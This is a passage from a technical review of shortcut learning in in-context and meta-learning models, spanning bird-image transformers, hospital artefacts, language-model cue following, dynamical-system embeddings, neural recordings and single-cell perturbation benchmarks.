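In the naive set-up, a transformer with 80 million weights was trained to predict each label from the examples before it. Its two million training sequences were all drawn from the same 4,795 pictures. It scored 87.0% with four examples and 84.8% with 512, so it was ignoring them. Each picture had the same label in every sequence, so the network could store the classification in its weights. This is the memorisation that Yin and colleagues described. The set-up also didn't discourage the network from using the background, because the background predicted the label as well for the queries as for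 the examples.

Harutyunyan and colleagues addressed memorisation by shuffling the order of the 768 numbers, using the same shuffle for all pictures in a sequence and a new one for each sequence. A classification stored in the weights no longer worked, so the network had to infer from the examples how the numbers relate to labels. Accuracy now rose with the number of examples, from 70.9% with four to 92.6% with 512.

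To discourage use of the background, they added a query q after every labelled example:

(x₁, y₁, q₁, x₂, y₂, q₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, qₙ).

They chose these intermediate queries so that the background was unrelated to the bird, and counted only the errors on them:

loss = (1/n) Σ CE(y_qᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where CE is the usual classification error (cross-entropy), y_qᵢ the correct label of the i-th query and ŷᵢ the prediction. They also changed which parts of the sequence the network could attend to. Each query has access to the examples before it and to itself, and nothing else has access to the query. One pass through the sequence therefore trains the network on every context length from 1 to n. When they balanced only the last query and left the rest of the naive set-up alone, the network improved at the full length but behaved much like the naive one at shorter lengths.

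The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with 512 examples. The three methods at the bottom are standard ones. 1-NN copies the label of the most similar example, ERM trains an ordinary classifier on the examples, and GroupDRO trains a classifier to do well on its worst group, which requires knowing each example's background.

| | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
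| Naive | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 | 84.1 |
| Naive, shuffled inputs | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 | 87.5 |
| Balanced queries | 86.9 | 82.1 | 27.5 | 86.9 |
| Balanced queries, shuffled inputs | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| 1-NN | 93.4 | 71.2 | 37.8 | 86.5 |
| ERM | 88.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 | 87.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 86.9 | 61.5 | 87.2 |

On plain Waterbirds, balanced queries gave no further benefit once the inputs were shuffled, and copying the nearest example's label scored highest. The shortcut was weak there because DINOv2's embeddings capture bird type much better than background. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings of 512 pictures could identify the bird type about 95% of the time, but the background only about 65%.

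For Waterbirds-severe, Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore planted a stronger signal. They added a fixed vector or its negative to each picture's embedding, depending on the background, and made the vector as large as an average embedding. On this dataset, combining balanced queries with shuffled inputs beat every other method. Shuffling alone lowered the naive score from 82.0% to 77.5%, because it made the network learn from a context that contained the shortcut, as with the slot machines.

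The combination helped most on CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a person in a photograph is blond and the shortcut is the person's sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence contradicts another, with words such as "never" as the shortcut. All the methods except the naive one scored within about a point of each other on MultiNLI, so it is a weak test of the repair.

The comparison with the standard methods is also uneven. Each of them learned from at most 512 examples, while the transformer had already trained on millions of sequences from the same task, and the researchers had used the background labels to balance the queries in those sequences. To check whether the network had memorised the pictures, Harutyunyan and colleagues rotated the inputs at test time. The scores did not change, which suggests it had not, but it could still have learned which feature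 to ignore.

The scores with only four examples support this. In most contexts of that size, every bird has its usual background, so the examples cannot show whether the label refers to the bird or the background. On Waterbirds-severe, the three standard methods scored between 5% and 8% with four examples, but the transformer with both changes scored 62%. It must have learned during training that the label refers to the bird.

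### Learning to ignore one background

A network that had learned a general method for spotting shortcuts should also work on other tasks. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this with the version that had both changes. Swapping the names of the two classes lowered its overall accuracy by only about two points. It scored 99.7% with 100 examples on new pairs of bird species without a planted shortcut, and 98.5% with 512 examples on unfamiliar amphibians and mammals.

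The network trained on plain Waterbirds failed when the shortcut was different. On Waterbirds-severe, it got every common combination right and every rare one wrong. When the researchers made the background the correct answer and the bird the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. Even in contexts where the bird did not predict the background, the network identified the background only 58.5% of the time. It had learned to ignore this particular background regardless of the examples in the context.

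The researchers then trained on many different tasks. They used 191 categories from iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, for training and kept 48 for testing. For each sequence, they picked two categories and planted a shortcut by grafting, which meant replacing a few of the numbers representing some pictures of one category with numbers from pictures of the other. The categories and the grafted positions changed from sequence to sequence, so the network could not simply learn to ignore one fixed feature.

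The best version also received each example's group as input, and a quarter of its training queries repeated an earlier example, which sped up early training. On unseen categories with 400 examples, it scored 99.1% on the rare combinations. GroupDRO scored 99.0% and even 1-NN scored 98.8%, so the test left almost no room to show an advantage.

With 256 examples, the network trained on iNaturalist scored 92.2% on plain Waterbirds, about as well as one trained on Waterbirds itself, but on Waterbirds-severe it scored 2.3%, against 78.6% for GroupDRO. Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the size of the added background vector and found that the network could handle it until it reached about 40% of an average picture's size. The network's training included no shortcut like this vector, which shifts every picture, whereas grafting changes only some of the numbers in some of the pictures.

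Shuffling the inputs had helped the networks trained with balanced queries on all four datasets, though only slightly on MultiNLI, but it made transfer from iNaturalist to Waterbirds-severe worse. Without shuffling, networks trained with balanced queries scored about 62 to 64% on this transfer. Harutyunyan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Variety in training therefore helped against shortcuts similar to the planted ones, but not against a shortcut of another form.

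### When more examples strengthen the shortcut

*Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) shows why a longer context need not correct the mistake. In the paper's simulated hospital, each patient's record contains a true health signal C and an artefact S of the hospital's equipment, in separate columns. A hidden factor, such as demographics, affects both S and the patient's recovery. S therefore helps predict recovery at that hospital without causing it, and stops helping at another hospital with different equipment.

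They first analyse ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights, fitted afresh to the examples in each context. With C and S scaled to the same variance, and S entering the record multiplied by α, the weights approach

w_C = ρ_C / (1 + λ) and w_S = α ρ_S / (α² + λ)

as the number of examples grows. Here ρ_C and ρ_S are the covariances of C and S with recovery. The weight on the artefact is zero only if ρ_S is zero. More patients from the same hospital make the estimate of ρ_S more precise, which does nothing to remove it, just as a longer sample made the lever-reading encoder more confident in the wrong machine.

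The formula also agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks do not favour a feature for being loud. The artefact's influence on the prediction is α²ρ_S / (α² + λ). With the λ of 0.001 that Vlontzos and colleagues used, this is within 1% of ρ_S for any α above about 0.32, so making the artefact louder than that barely changes its influence.

They then measured directly how much each model relied on the artefact. For each patient, they replaced S with a value from elsewhere and recorded how far the prediction moved. They did the same with C, then divided the average movement for S by the average for C. This ratio closely followed ρ_S/ρ_C, both for ridge regression (a correlation of 0.997) and for TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables (0.979). When the artefact was strong, larger contexts raised the ratio by a factor of up to 1.74. TabPFN relied on the health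 signal more than ridge regression did in most settings, but relied on the artefact more when it was strong and loud.

Vlontzos and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as failure, which is a little harsh. The replacement artefacts come from a site with a different average, so a typical swap of S is about 1.5 times as large as a swap of C. A model that weighted S and C equally would therefore have a ratio of about 1.5.

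Their remedy, S-swap, changes the context but not the model. It adds altered examples so that the artefact is no longer correlated with recovery. This cut the ratio by 74% for ridge regression and 98.8% for TabPFN, which also became 8.4 times as sensitive to the health signal. The method resembles Dorfman and colleagues' policy replaying, but is applied when the model is in use rather than during training. Vlontzos and colleagues say that S-swap needs only rough labels for the sites. Measuring whether it worked is harder, because the ratio requires separating C from S, and that separation can only be estimated in real records.

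### The right vector, badly used

So far the fault has been in what the network takes from its context. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) asked whether forcing a network to find the right description of the task would make it generalise better.

Mittal and colleagues compared two designs of equal size. The unrestricted one is an ordinary transformer, in which the query can attend to every example. The model can then predict by averaging the labels of similar examples, without working out the rule behind them. They call this a shortcut, using the word more broadly than in the bird experiments, since no artefact is involved. But this method may also fail for queries unlike the examples.

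In the other design, one transformer compresses the examples into a short vector z, and a second network predicts from z and the query alone. The river models have the same form, ŷ = f(x, z). The bottleneck is meant to prevent the second network from comparing the query with individual examples. If the data follow y = wᵀx, for instance, z only has to contain the weights w.

The tasks were regression and classification with known rules, pattern puzzles from intelligence tests, a game of potions and stones, and a real dataset in which biologists had switched off genes in cells. For regression and classification, the out-of-distribution test used queries spread three times as widely as in training. For the other tasks, the test used hidden rules that were new combinations of familiar parts, such as a set of genes that had never been switched off together.

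Both designs did well on data like the training data, and the unrestricted one was slightly better. The bottleneck still gave no clear benefit outside that range. In regression, both designs got much worse, though the unrestricted one declined a little less. In the other tasks, both generalised fairly well and about equally.

The vector did not cause the problem. In most tasks, Mittal and colleagues could read the true hidden variables from z with a simple linear model, even though the training loss did not explicitly require z to encode them. Adding a loss that did require this hardly improved the predictions. When the researchers edited z to describe a different task, the predictions changed to fit that task. They could not find a part of the unrestricted transformer that they could edit with the same effect.

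They then replaced the second network with the true function. In linear regression, for example, the model now multiplied z (after a linear conversion) by the query. The out-of-distribution errors fell sharply, and the model effectively solved most of the tasks. In those tasks, the encoder had inferred the hidden variables, but the learned predictor had imitated the true function well only over the range of queries seen in training. The exception was a regression task whose hidden variables were all the weights of a small neural network, which were probably too hard to infer from the examples.

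A good embedding can therefore still lead to bad predictions, because the predictor that uses it has also learned from limited data. A river's vector might describe its soil and slope correctly, and the forecast could still fail in a flood larger than any in the training records. Improving the encoder would not fix that failure. This cause is much harder to confirm for a real river, because nobody has the true function to substitute for the predictor.

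The regression tests also never exposed the encoder to a context shift, since only the queries changed and the examples came from the same distribution as in training. In the robot tests of Nakhaei and colleagues, however, the encoder was usually the main source of error.

### Language models

Researchers began their experiments on language models by planting cues in prompts. In 2023, Ruixiang Tang and others called these models "lazy learners" because they picked up accidental patterns in the examples. By 2024, Rui Song and others had surveyed the problem. A 2024 test suite by Yuan and others covered six kinds of shortcut, including word overlap, negation and position.

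Pretrained models are biased toward some features before they see any examples. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models with examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models were strongly biased toward using a text's sentiment rather than its punctuation. An instruction or a meaningful label could shift such biases, but strong ones were hard to overcome. A bias toward the intended feature helps the model avoid a shortcut, while a bias toward another feature makes the shortcut harder to avoid.

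As in the robot recordings, the examples in a prompt may fit more than one rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models of 30 and 235 billion weights with either examples that fitted several rules or examples that pointed to one. Accuracy was higher with the second kind on both tasks, and the gap generally widened with more examples. Adding a few clear examples to an ambiguous prompt can sometimes lead the model to the intended rule. When the task is to turn present-tense verbs into past tense, "cut → cut" fits both that rule and copying. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traces how Gemma-2 2B handles a mix of clear and ambiguous examples. The model's representations of the clear examples take in information from the ambiguous ones, and this lets them override the copying rule.

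*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested an extreme case in which all eight examples had the same label. When every example was labelled "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights correctly labelled at most 12% of descriptions of dogs. With both labels in the examples, they got 51 to 86% right. The lower end of that range is no better than guessing, so the clearest case is the largest model, Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%.

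In one of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured the correct answer almost every time, but later layers reversed it. Liu also copied internal activity from a prompt with correct labels into three layers of another model, Pythia-1B. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the normal prompt. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, similarly found that models given prompts with a single corrupted example encoded both the right and the wrong rule in their middle layers. Switching off a few components improved performance by over 10%. In both studies, as with the bottleneck, having the right information did not ensure a correct answer.

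It is less certain that Liu's models were wrong. Eight examples all labelled "cat" fit the rule "always answer cat". Liu therefore also labelled the examples with a mixture of nonsense words, and the models gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability and the right answer less than 0.2%. Liu takes this as evidence against the view that the models infer the task. But a person who labels every animal with a nonsense word presumably expects another nonsense word, so the models' behaviour may still be a reasonable response to an odd prompt.

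*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts an answer as shortcut reasoning if the answer is correct with a planted hint and wrong without it.

The obvious fix is to train a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. According to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), this makes models follow cues less but does not teach them which cues to follow. The bird network likewise ignored the background even when the background was the answer. When cues were planted in examples, the study's models often answered all the examples again before the query, so a program that read only the first line scored the wrong answer. Correcting this lowered the untrained Gemma model's average on held-out cues from 0.596 to 0.546.

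Cues planted in training data have uneven effects too. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a marker seen with factual questions in training made an agent run needless searches on maths problems, but markers seen with maths problems rarely made it run needless code. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), models that wrote out their reasoning often followed a planted signal even when it was no longer linked to the answer.

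### What a planted shortcut leaves out

In most of these experiments, researchers plant one strong artefact and record where it is, but real data contain many. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real questions about images, and 15 models that handle both images and text often relied on them. Training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

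Balancing the queries becomes impractical with many artefacts. Waterbirds has two classes and one artefact with two values, so there are four groups to balance. Twenty such artefacts would have more than a million combinations, but Waterbirds has only 4,795 training pictures.

Weak artefacts can also add up. If twenty independent artefacts each point to the right label 60% of the time, a model that combines them is right about 81% of the time. Removing any one of them would hardly change its predictions, so a test that removes one at a time could miss the shortcut, just as shuffling one descriptor at a time could for the groundwater wells.

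The hardest difference to overcome is that real artefacts are unlabelled. Harutyunyan and colleagues needed to know each picture's background to build their queries, and they argue that with data from a single environment, such labels are generally necessary to tell the artefact from the real signal. Hospitals and river agencies usually know which site a record came from, and S-swap uses this kind of label. But sites differ in their patients or rivers as well as in their instruments, and a site label does not separate differences in the instruments from the rest.

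## Moving to differently sampled data: physical systems, neural recordings and cells

Two instruments can differ in something as simple as how often they take a reading. Suppose a quantity decays at rate k and an instrument records it every Δt. Each reading is then the previous one multiplied by

z = exp(−kΔt),

so a model that forecasts one reading ahead can use z as its context embedding. With k = 1 and Δt = 0.1, z is 0.905. If another laboratory records the same system every 0.2, z is 0.819. To a model that has only seen the shorter interval, 0.819 means k = 2, because exp(−2 × 0.1) is the same number.

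This mistake doesn't affect forecasts of the second laboratory's next reading, since 0.819 is the right factor for that laboratory, so a known-source test wouldn't detect it. It does affect forecasts over a given length of time. Of 100 units, 36.8 remain after one unit of time, but a model that assumes k = 2 predicts 13.5.

Giving the model Δt removes the error, because the model can then calculate k = −ln(z)/Δt, which is 1 in both laboratories. Learning in continuous time also removes the error. The model learns the rate of change, dx/dt = −kx, and a numerical solver adds up the change over the time between two readings.

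Both solutions require the times of the readings. If Δt is unknown and differs between sources, the records determine only the product kΔt. A system with k = 1 read every 0.2 and a system with k = 2 read every 0.1 produce identical records, so no encoder can tell them apart, however much data it gets. An unknown interval that all sources share is less serious, since it rescales every k by the same factor.

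Other differences between instruments may matter less or be harder to correct. In the table, the true rate is always 1 and the model's assumed interval is 0.1.

| Instrument | Fitted z | Inferred k |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.00 |
| Reads every 0.2 | 0.819 | 2.00 |
| Reads every 0.1, doubles every value | 0.905 | 1.00 |
| Reads every 0.1, with random errors | 0.823 | 1.95 |

Doubling every value has no effect, because the factor cancels out in the ratio of one reading to the next. Random errors make the decay look faster. Here their mean square is a tenth of the signal's, so a least-squares fit of each reading to the one before it gives z/1.1 instead of z. The noisy instrument looks almost the same as the one that reads every 0.2, but supplying Δt would not correct for the noise.

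### Vectors that track physical constants

With simulated physical systems, researchers know the true constants and can compare them with the learned vectors. CoDA, the method in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, works in continuous time. A neural network predicts the rate of change, and each system gets its own version of the network's weights,

θ = θ₀ + Wz.

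All systems share θ₀ and the matrix W, called a linear hypernetwork because it produces weights for another network. The vector z has only one or two entries, and training includes a penalty that keeps the changes Wz small. For a new system, gradient descent fits only z, usually to a single trajectory.

In one test, nine predator–prey systems differed in two constants, which set how fast predators eat prey and how fast the predators multiply as a result. The researchers learned a conversion from vectors to constants on these nine systems and then applied it to 2,601 combinations of the constants. The average error was 0.15% for combinations within the training range and 0.73% for those outside it. For a fluid whose viscosity varied, the errors were 0.10% and 0.51%. Vectors that only identified the training systems could not produce such estimates for new systems.

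A theorem in the paper partly explains this success. One can recover the constants of new systems exactly from their fitted vectors if everything is linear, the vector has as many entries as there are varying constants, and the model is correct for enough systems with known constants. For nonlinear systems, the guarantee covers only vectors close to zero, which is consistent with the larger errors outside the training range.

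*Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* also works in continuous time but gives the vector to the network as an input. During training, it forecasts each system partly from the vectors of other systems. If zⱼ belongs to another system, the model uses the approximation

f(x, z) ≈ f(x, zⱼ) + ∇_z f(x, zⱼ)(z − zⱼ),

and training penalises errors in the resulting forecast. (One version of the method adds a second-order term.) The approximation is accurate only if the network responds smoothly to the vector, so this should keep the vectors close together and let systems share information.

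However, this does not rule out source identifiers when the vectors are long. The pendulum test had 25 training systems and vectors of 256 numbers, so each system could have a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The network could then use each position to switch on one system's dynamics. Such a network is linear in z, so the approximation would be exact and the forecasts could be perfect. The paper's theorem that, under certain conditions, the physical constants are a linear function of the training vectors would also hold for these vectors.

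Results on new systems are better evidence. The pendulum vectors for new strengths of gravity were close to those for similar strengths. With a vector fitted to one trajectory from each of two new pendulums, the model had a mean squared error of 0.00004, compared with 0.459 for networks trained from scratch on the same data. In a predator–prey test, the researchers used nine training systems to learn a conversion from vectors to the true constants, and it also worked on four new systems. The vectors in this test had only two numbers each, which left little room for arbitrary labels.

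### The same sampling in training and testing

In both papers' main experiments, the new systems had different physics but were sampled the same way. CoDA's predator–prey data always had a sampling interval of 0.5 and starting populations between 1 and 3. The pendulum data always had an interval of 0.25, and the starting angles and speeds came from the same distribution in training and testing. These are new-source tests without a context shift. According to the CoDA paper, the method can train at one time resolution and work at another. Its continuous-time design allows this when the times are known, but the paper's experiments keep the interval fixed for each system.

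The error from assuming the wrong sampling interval would depend on the system. If a pendulum's record contained only angles, an interval twice as long as the model assumed would make gravity look four times as strong, because acceleration depends on time squared. But the actual records also include angular velocity, so the wrong interval could be detected because the angle would change twice as much as the velocity implied.

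A constant that is the same in every system can reveal an unknown sampling interval. In the predator–prey systems, two of the four constants, the growth rate of the prey and the death rate of the predators, were always 0.5. If the interval doubled but the model still used the old one, all four rates would appear to double. A vector that can adjust only the other two rates could not fit such a record well, and the poor fit would show that the interval was wrong. The decay example has only one rate, so it has no such check.

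Coverage, meaning which states a record contains, can also limit what a vector can describe. In both papers' simulations of yeast metabolism, one of the varying constants, K, affects the reaction only through the term (s/K)⁴, where s is a chemical concentration. This term is added to 1, so K makes almost no difference when s is a fifth of K and the term is 0.0016. If s were at most a fifth of K in every reading from a new system, an encoder would have to guess K, probably from the values common in training. Neither paper tests a change in coverage like this.

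*Neural Context Flows* includes one direct test of a change in measurement. The paper trained a model on clean predator–prey data, added random noise to the single trajectory from each new system, and fitted a vector to it. The noise levels were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, compared with starting populations between 1 and 3. The recovered constants stayed close to the true ones, although at the highest noise level the estimates outside the training range were noticeably worse. Fitting a whole trajectory from its first reading probably helps, because errors in later readings affect only the targets, whereas in the decay example every noisy reading was also an input.

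This test shows that the method tolerates some noise, but not that it would avoid a shortcut. None of the training systems had noise, so noise could not distinguish them. A test for shortcuts would correlate the noise level with a physical constant across the training systems, then reverse that correlation in the new systems.

### Separate parts for each neural recording

The CoDA paper lists sensor characteristics, physical constants and external forces among the contexts a model should account for. If one vector has to cover all of them, it mixes differences in measurement with differences in physics. An alternative is to give each data source its own measurement parameters, so that the context embedding only has to describe the system.

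Neural recordings are a natural place to try this. Electrodes in two animals record different neurons, usually in different numbers, and even in one animal the responses of neurons drift over time. Vermani, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Dynamical State Space Models for Integrative Neural Data Analysis*, therefore split the model in two. In simplified notation,

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, z) + noise,
yₜ = C sₜ + D + noise.

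Here y is the measured activity and s is a hidden state with fewer dimensions. Each recording has its own readout, C and D, which converts the hidden state into the activity of that recording's neurons. The context embedding z adjusts the shared dynamics f through a hypernetwork. Each recording also has its own *read-in network*, which converts its data to a common format. A context encoder shared by all recordings then computes z from the converted data.

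Vermani and colleagues first simulated 20 recordings in which the hidden state moved around a circle at different speeds. Each recording had its own random readout of 30 to 100 channels. A model with separate readouts but no embedding made poor forecasts, because one set of dynamics could not fit all the speeds. Adding a single-number embedding made the forecasts good, and the number closely followed the true speed.

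The readout can only account for differences that a change of coordinates could produce. For example, mirroring the hidden state and adjusting C to match leaves the measured activity unchanged, so the activity is not enough to determine whether the hidden states in two recordings rotate in the same direction. No linear change of coordinates alters the speed of a rotation, so z has to encode the speed.

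A difference in sampling interval would also be encoded in z, because the readout acts on one moment at a time. Recording half as often would make a rotation look twice as fast, as in the decay example. Vermani and colleagues used the same interval for all 20 recordings and sorted the real neural data into 20-millisecond bins. This removed the difference in timing before training, leaving the separate parts to handle the choice of neurons.

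A new recording has no readout or read-in network, so someone has to train both on data from that recording. On three simulated recordings left out of training, the forecasts improved with the number of trajectories available for this step. The score is r², where 1 is perfect:

| Trajectories from the new recording | 1 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dynamics with an embedding | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
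| Separate model for each recording | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Shared dynamics without an embedding | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.13 |

Shared knowledge helped most with one trajectory and made no difference with eight. The embeddings also moved closer to the correct place as the number of trajectories grew. This makes sense because the encoder receives its data through the new read-in network, and a badly trained read-in network would distort z.

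### What the clusters in the motor cortex mean

The real recordings came from the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement. In 40 sessions, two animals moved a handle towards one of eight targets. In four other sessions, two different animals reached for targets on a touch screen, sometimes around obstacles. The embeddings formed distinct groups by task and animal.

The groups in the plot could reflect the task, the animals or the equipment. No animal did both tasks in the training data, and the equipment also differed between tasks, so the plot cannot show that the embedding separates the tasks themselves.

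The separate parts also don't prevent z from merely identifying each recording. A read-in network could add a distinctive constant to the data from its own recording, and the encoder could learn to recognise it. The training loss penalises information in z, but z might still encode the recording's identity if this improves the forecasts enough to outweigh the penalty.

Another experiment by Vermani and colleagues shows why clear groups in the embeddings are weak evidence that a model will perform well on new recordings. They trained the model on four sessions, one from each animal. The embeddings formed clear groups by task and animal, as they had with the full set of 44 sessions, but the model did poorly on new sessions with few trials. The model trained on all 44 sessions forecast hand movements well in new sessions from familiar animals, and its forecasts for an animal absent from training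 became good as the number of trials grew.

### When the laboratory and the biology coincide

Biologists who measure gene activity in single cells face a similar problem. They process cells in groups called *batches*, which differ in chemicals, machines and handling. scVI, a widely used model for such data, represents each cell as a vector z, and its decoder reconstructs the cell's gene activity from z and a batch label. The decoder can use the label to account for the batch's effect, which reduces the need for z to encode it.

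This works only if the batches overlap in their biology. Suppose laboratory A measures only skin cells and laboratory B only blood cells, and a gene's measured expression is 10 in A and 14 in B. The difference of 4 could be due to biology, the laboratories, or any mixture of the two, and measuring more cells of the same kinds would not tell us which.

Suppose both laboratories also measure the same liver tissue, and the reading is 8 in A and 11 in B. If each laboratory shifts all cell types by the same amount, the laboratories account for 3 of the difference of 4, and biology accounts for 1. This overlap serves the same purpose as policy replaying in reinforcement learning.

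When batches share no cell types, a batch variable can also hide real biology. Models of this type penalise information in z but take the batch label as input without penalty. If one batch held skin cells and the other blood cells, the model would minimise the penalty by attributing the whole difference between them to the label. The vectors for the two cell types would then be more alike than they should, and a researcher might mistake this for a successful correction.

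A new batch is also a problem because the decoder was not trained with its label. One can train new parameters on cells from the batch, as with the neural recordings, or reuse an old batch's label. Reusing a label assumes that the two batches were processed similarly, which may be uncertain.

### Scores that reward the average response

Differences between groups can also make predictions look better than they are. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) examined models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes after a *perturbation*, in which an experimenter alters a gene, for example by switching it off. These models need some representation of the altered gene to tell perturbations apart. The researchers tested three models, CPA, GEARS and scGPT, on ten datasets covering five cell lines, holding out a quarter of the perturbations from each dataset.

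A very simple baseline for these models is the average of all perturbed cells in the training data, which gives the same answer for every altered gene. Predictions are usually scored by the correlation between the predicted and actual changes relative to untreated control cells. For perturbations of a single gene, the baseline scored higher than the models on all ten datasets.

The reason is that perturbed cells often differ from control cells in a common way. The actual change for gene g can be written as

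Δ_g = m + d_g,

where m is the average change and d_g is specific to the gene. If the two parts are equally large and at right angles, the cosine of the angle between Δ_g and m is 0.71. A model could therefore seem to predict the change quite well without knowing anything about the gene.

Viñas Torné and colleagues measured this cosine, which is closely related to the correlation score, in each dataset. It averaged 0.76 in a dataset whose altered genes all came from one biological process, but 0.32 in a genome-wide dataset. Across the ten datasets, the cosine's correlation with the models' scores was 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. The models' predictions for different genes were also similar to each other and to the baseline, which resembles the failure in which a model's predictions don't depend on its context embedding.

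The shared change m is partly an artefact of which genes researchers choose to alter, because a narrow choice produces similar changes throughout a dataset. It is also partly biological. Many perturbations damage chromosomes, and some cells respond by halting their cell cycle. In the RPE1 cell line, 46% of perturbed cells were in the G1 phase, compared with 25% of control cells. When Viñas Torné and colleagues selected perturbed cells whose cell-cycle phases matched the controls more closely, the correlation scores fell significantly.

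Their evaluation method, also called Systema, measures changes from the average of the perturbed groups instead of from the control cells. This largely removes m, so a model has to predict d_g to score well. All the models then scored low on new single-gene perturbations, with scGPT slightly ahead. Viñas Torné and colleagues also checked whether each prediction was closer to the actual result for the right gene than to the results for other genes. On average, the models barely beat the baseline.

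scGPT had learned something beyond the average, however. It did better with genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. It could also partly distinguish perturbations that cause high chromosomal instability from those that cause little, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Measuring from the perturbed average has a drawback similar to that of a batch variable, because it removes everything the group has in common, including the halted growth cycle. The resulting score is useful for testing whether a model can tell genes apart, but not for measuring how strongly cells respond to perturbation in general. Viñas Torné and colleagues note that it is insensitive to the strength of a perturbation and works less well for weak ones.

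The held-out perturbations came from the same experiments as the training data, so these tests do not show how the models would do on a new cell type. CPA was designed for new cell types and doses, not new genes, so its low scores here are weak evidence of how well it does its intended job. The average response can also differ between cell types. The shift towards G1 was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack the working p53 protein that helps to halt the cell cycle in RPE1. A model that had learned the average response of RPE1 would probably overestimate this shift in K562. Holding out an entire cell line could expose the error, but if that line also came from a different laboratory, the test could not separate the effect of the cells from that of the laboratory.

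## Audits of trained models: cameras, hospitals, robots and peptides

Researchers also look for traces of the data's source in datasets and models that other people built for practical use. The oldest check of this kind dates from 2011, when Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name the collection that a photograph came from. According to *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), the classifier succeeded, and models trained on one collection did poorly on others.

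Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with larger and more varied collections, and modern networks still did very well. As a control, they drew several random samples from a single collection and treated each sample as a separate collection. No pattern separates such samples, so a network can memorise its training pictures but learns nothing that helps with new ones. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists later versions of the game for licence plates, driving scenes and brain scans.

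Success at this game shows that the data differ by source, but a model trained for another purpose may discard the difference. Three claims about such a model need separate evidence: the source is *readable* from the model's vectors, the model *uses* it to make predictions, and this use *harms* those predictions when the source changes. A probe tests only whether the source is readable.

A network may not use a cue even if the cue strongly predicts the class. Dalal and colleagues mention a model that named the right class 49% of the time from only eight background pixels per plant photograph, against 2.6% by chance, but a network that sees the whole plant might ignore those pixels. In their own audit of farm images, they looked for neurons that respond to visual properties such as texture. They confirmed 40.5% of the candidate links between neurons and properties on a dataset where networks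 relied moderately on context, but only 19.2% on one where networks relied on it heavily. The properties one can interpret inside a network are therefore a poor guide to how much its predictions depend on context.

Most of the models below are general encoders, which turn a single picture or molecule into a vector. Such a vector is not a context embedding, but engineers may build one from it. The AlphaEarth study of rivers, for example, averaged a general encoder's vectors over each basin. The forecasting model can use any artefact that remains in the vectors.

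### Cameras that leave a mark

The camera, its settings, JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing all leave traces in a photograph that people rarely notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether image encoders keep these traces. They reprocessed pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with random settings and trained a linear probe to recover those settings from the encoders' vectors. Because the settings were random, the probe could not infer them from what the picture showed.

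This test covered four encoder designs (ConvNeXt, FlexiViT, Swin and ViT), each trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories or on a larger version with about 21,000. The probes recovered the settings well above chance from all of them. They also recovered properties of the camera, such as its make and aperture, but this evidence is weaker because those labels came from real photographs, in which camera properties can correlate with the subject. Football pictures, for instance, tend to have long focal lengths, so a probe might infer the focal length from the subject.

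To test whether encoders use compression traces, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test picture by its most similar reference pictures. In one arrangement, the reference pictures with the correct label shared the test picture's JPEG setting and the rest did not. In the other, the reference pictures with wrong labels shared it instead. An encoder that ignores compression would score the same in both arrangements, so the difference in scores measures how much the traces distort classification by content.

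For a network trained on computer-generated pictures, the gap was 2.0 points for JPEG compression and 6.1 for resizing, and the probe recovered the settings 29.9% and 61.6% of the time. Stojnić and colleagues call these results comparable to those from training on real photographs. The gap compares the most helpful arrangement with the most misleading one, so the traces affect judgements only modestly.

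They attribute this to a correlation between compression and content in the training data. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), is 0.047 for the smaller ImageNet and 0.067 for the larger. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but that version also has more pictures and categories, so the stronger correlation may not be the cause.

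In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each category and recompressed the training pictures, varying how often a picture got its category's setting. When setting and category were uncorrelated, the setting could be predicted from a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures with close to chance accuracy. As the correlation grew, the setting became easier to predict, the gap widened, and accuracy on the original test pictures eventually fell. Accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed by the same rule as the training data. A known-source test would therefore have given higher scores to encoders that had become worse at recognising unaltered pictures.

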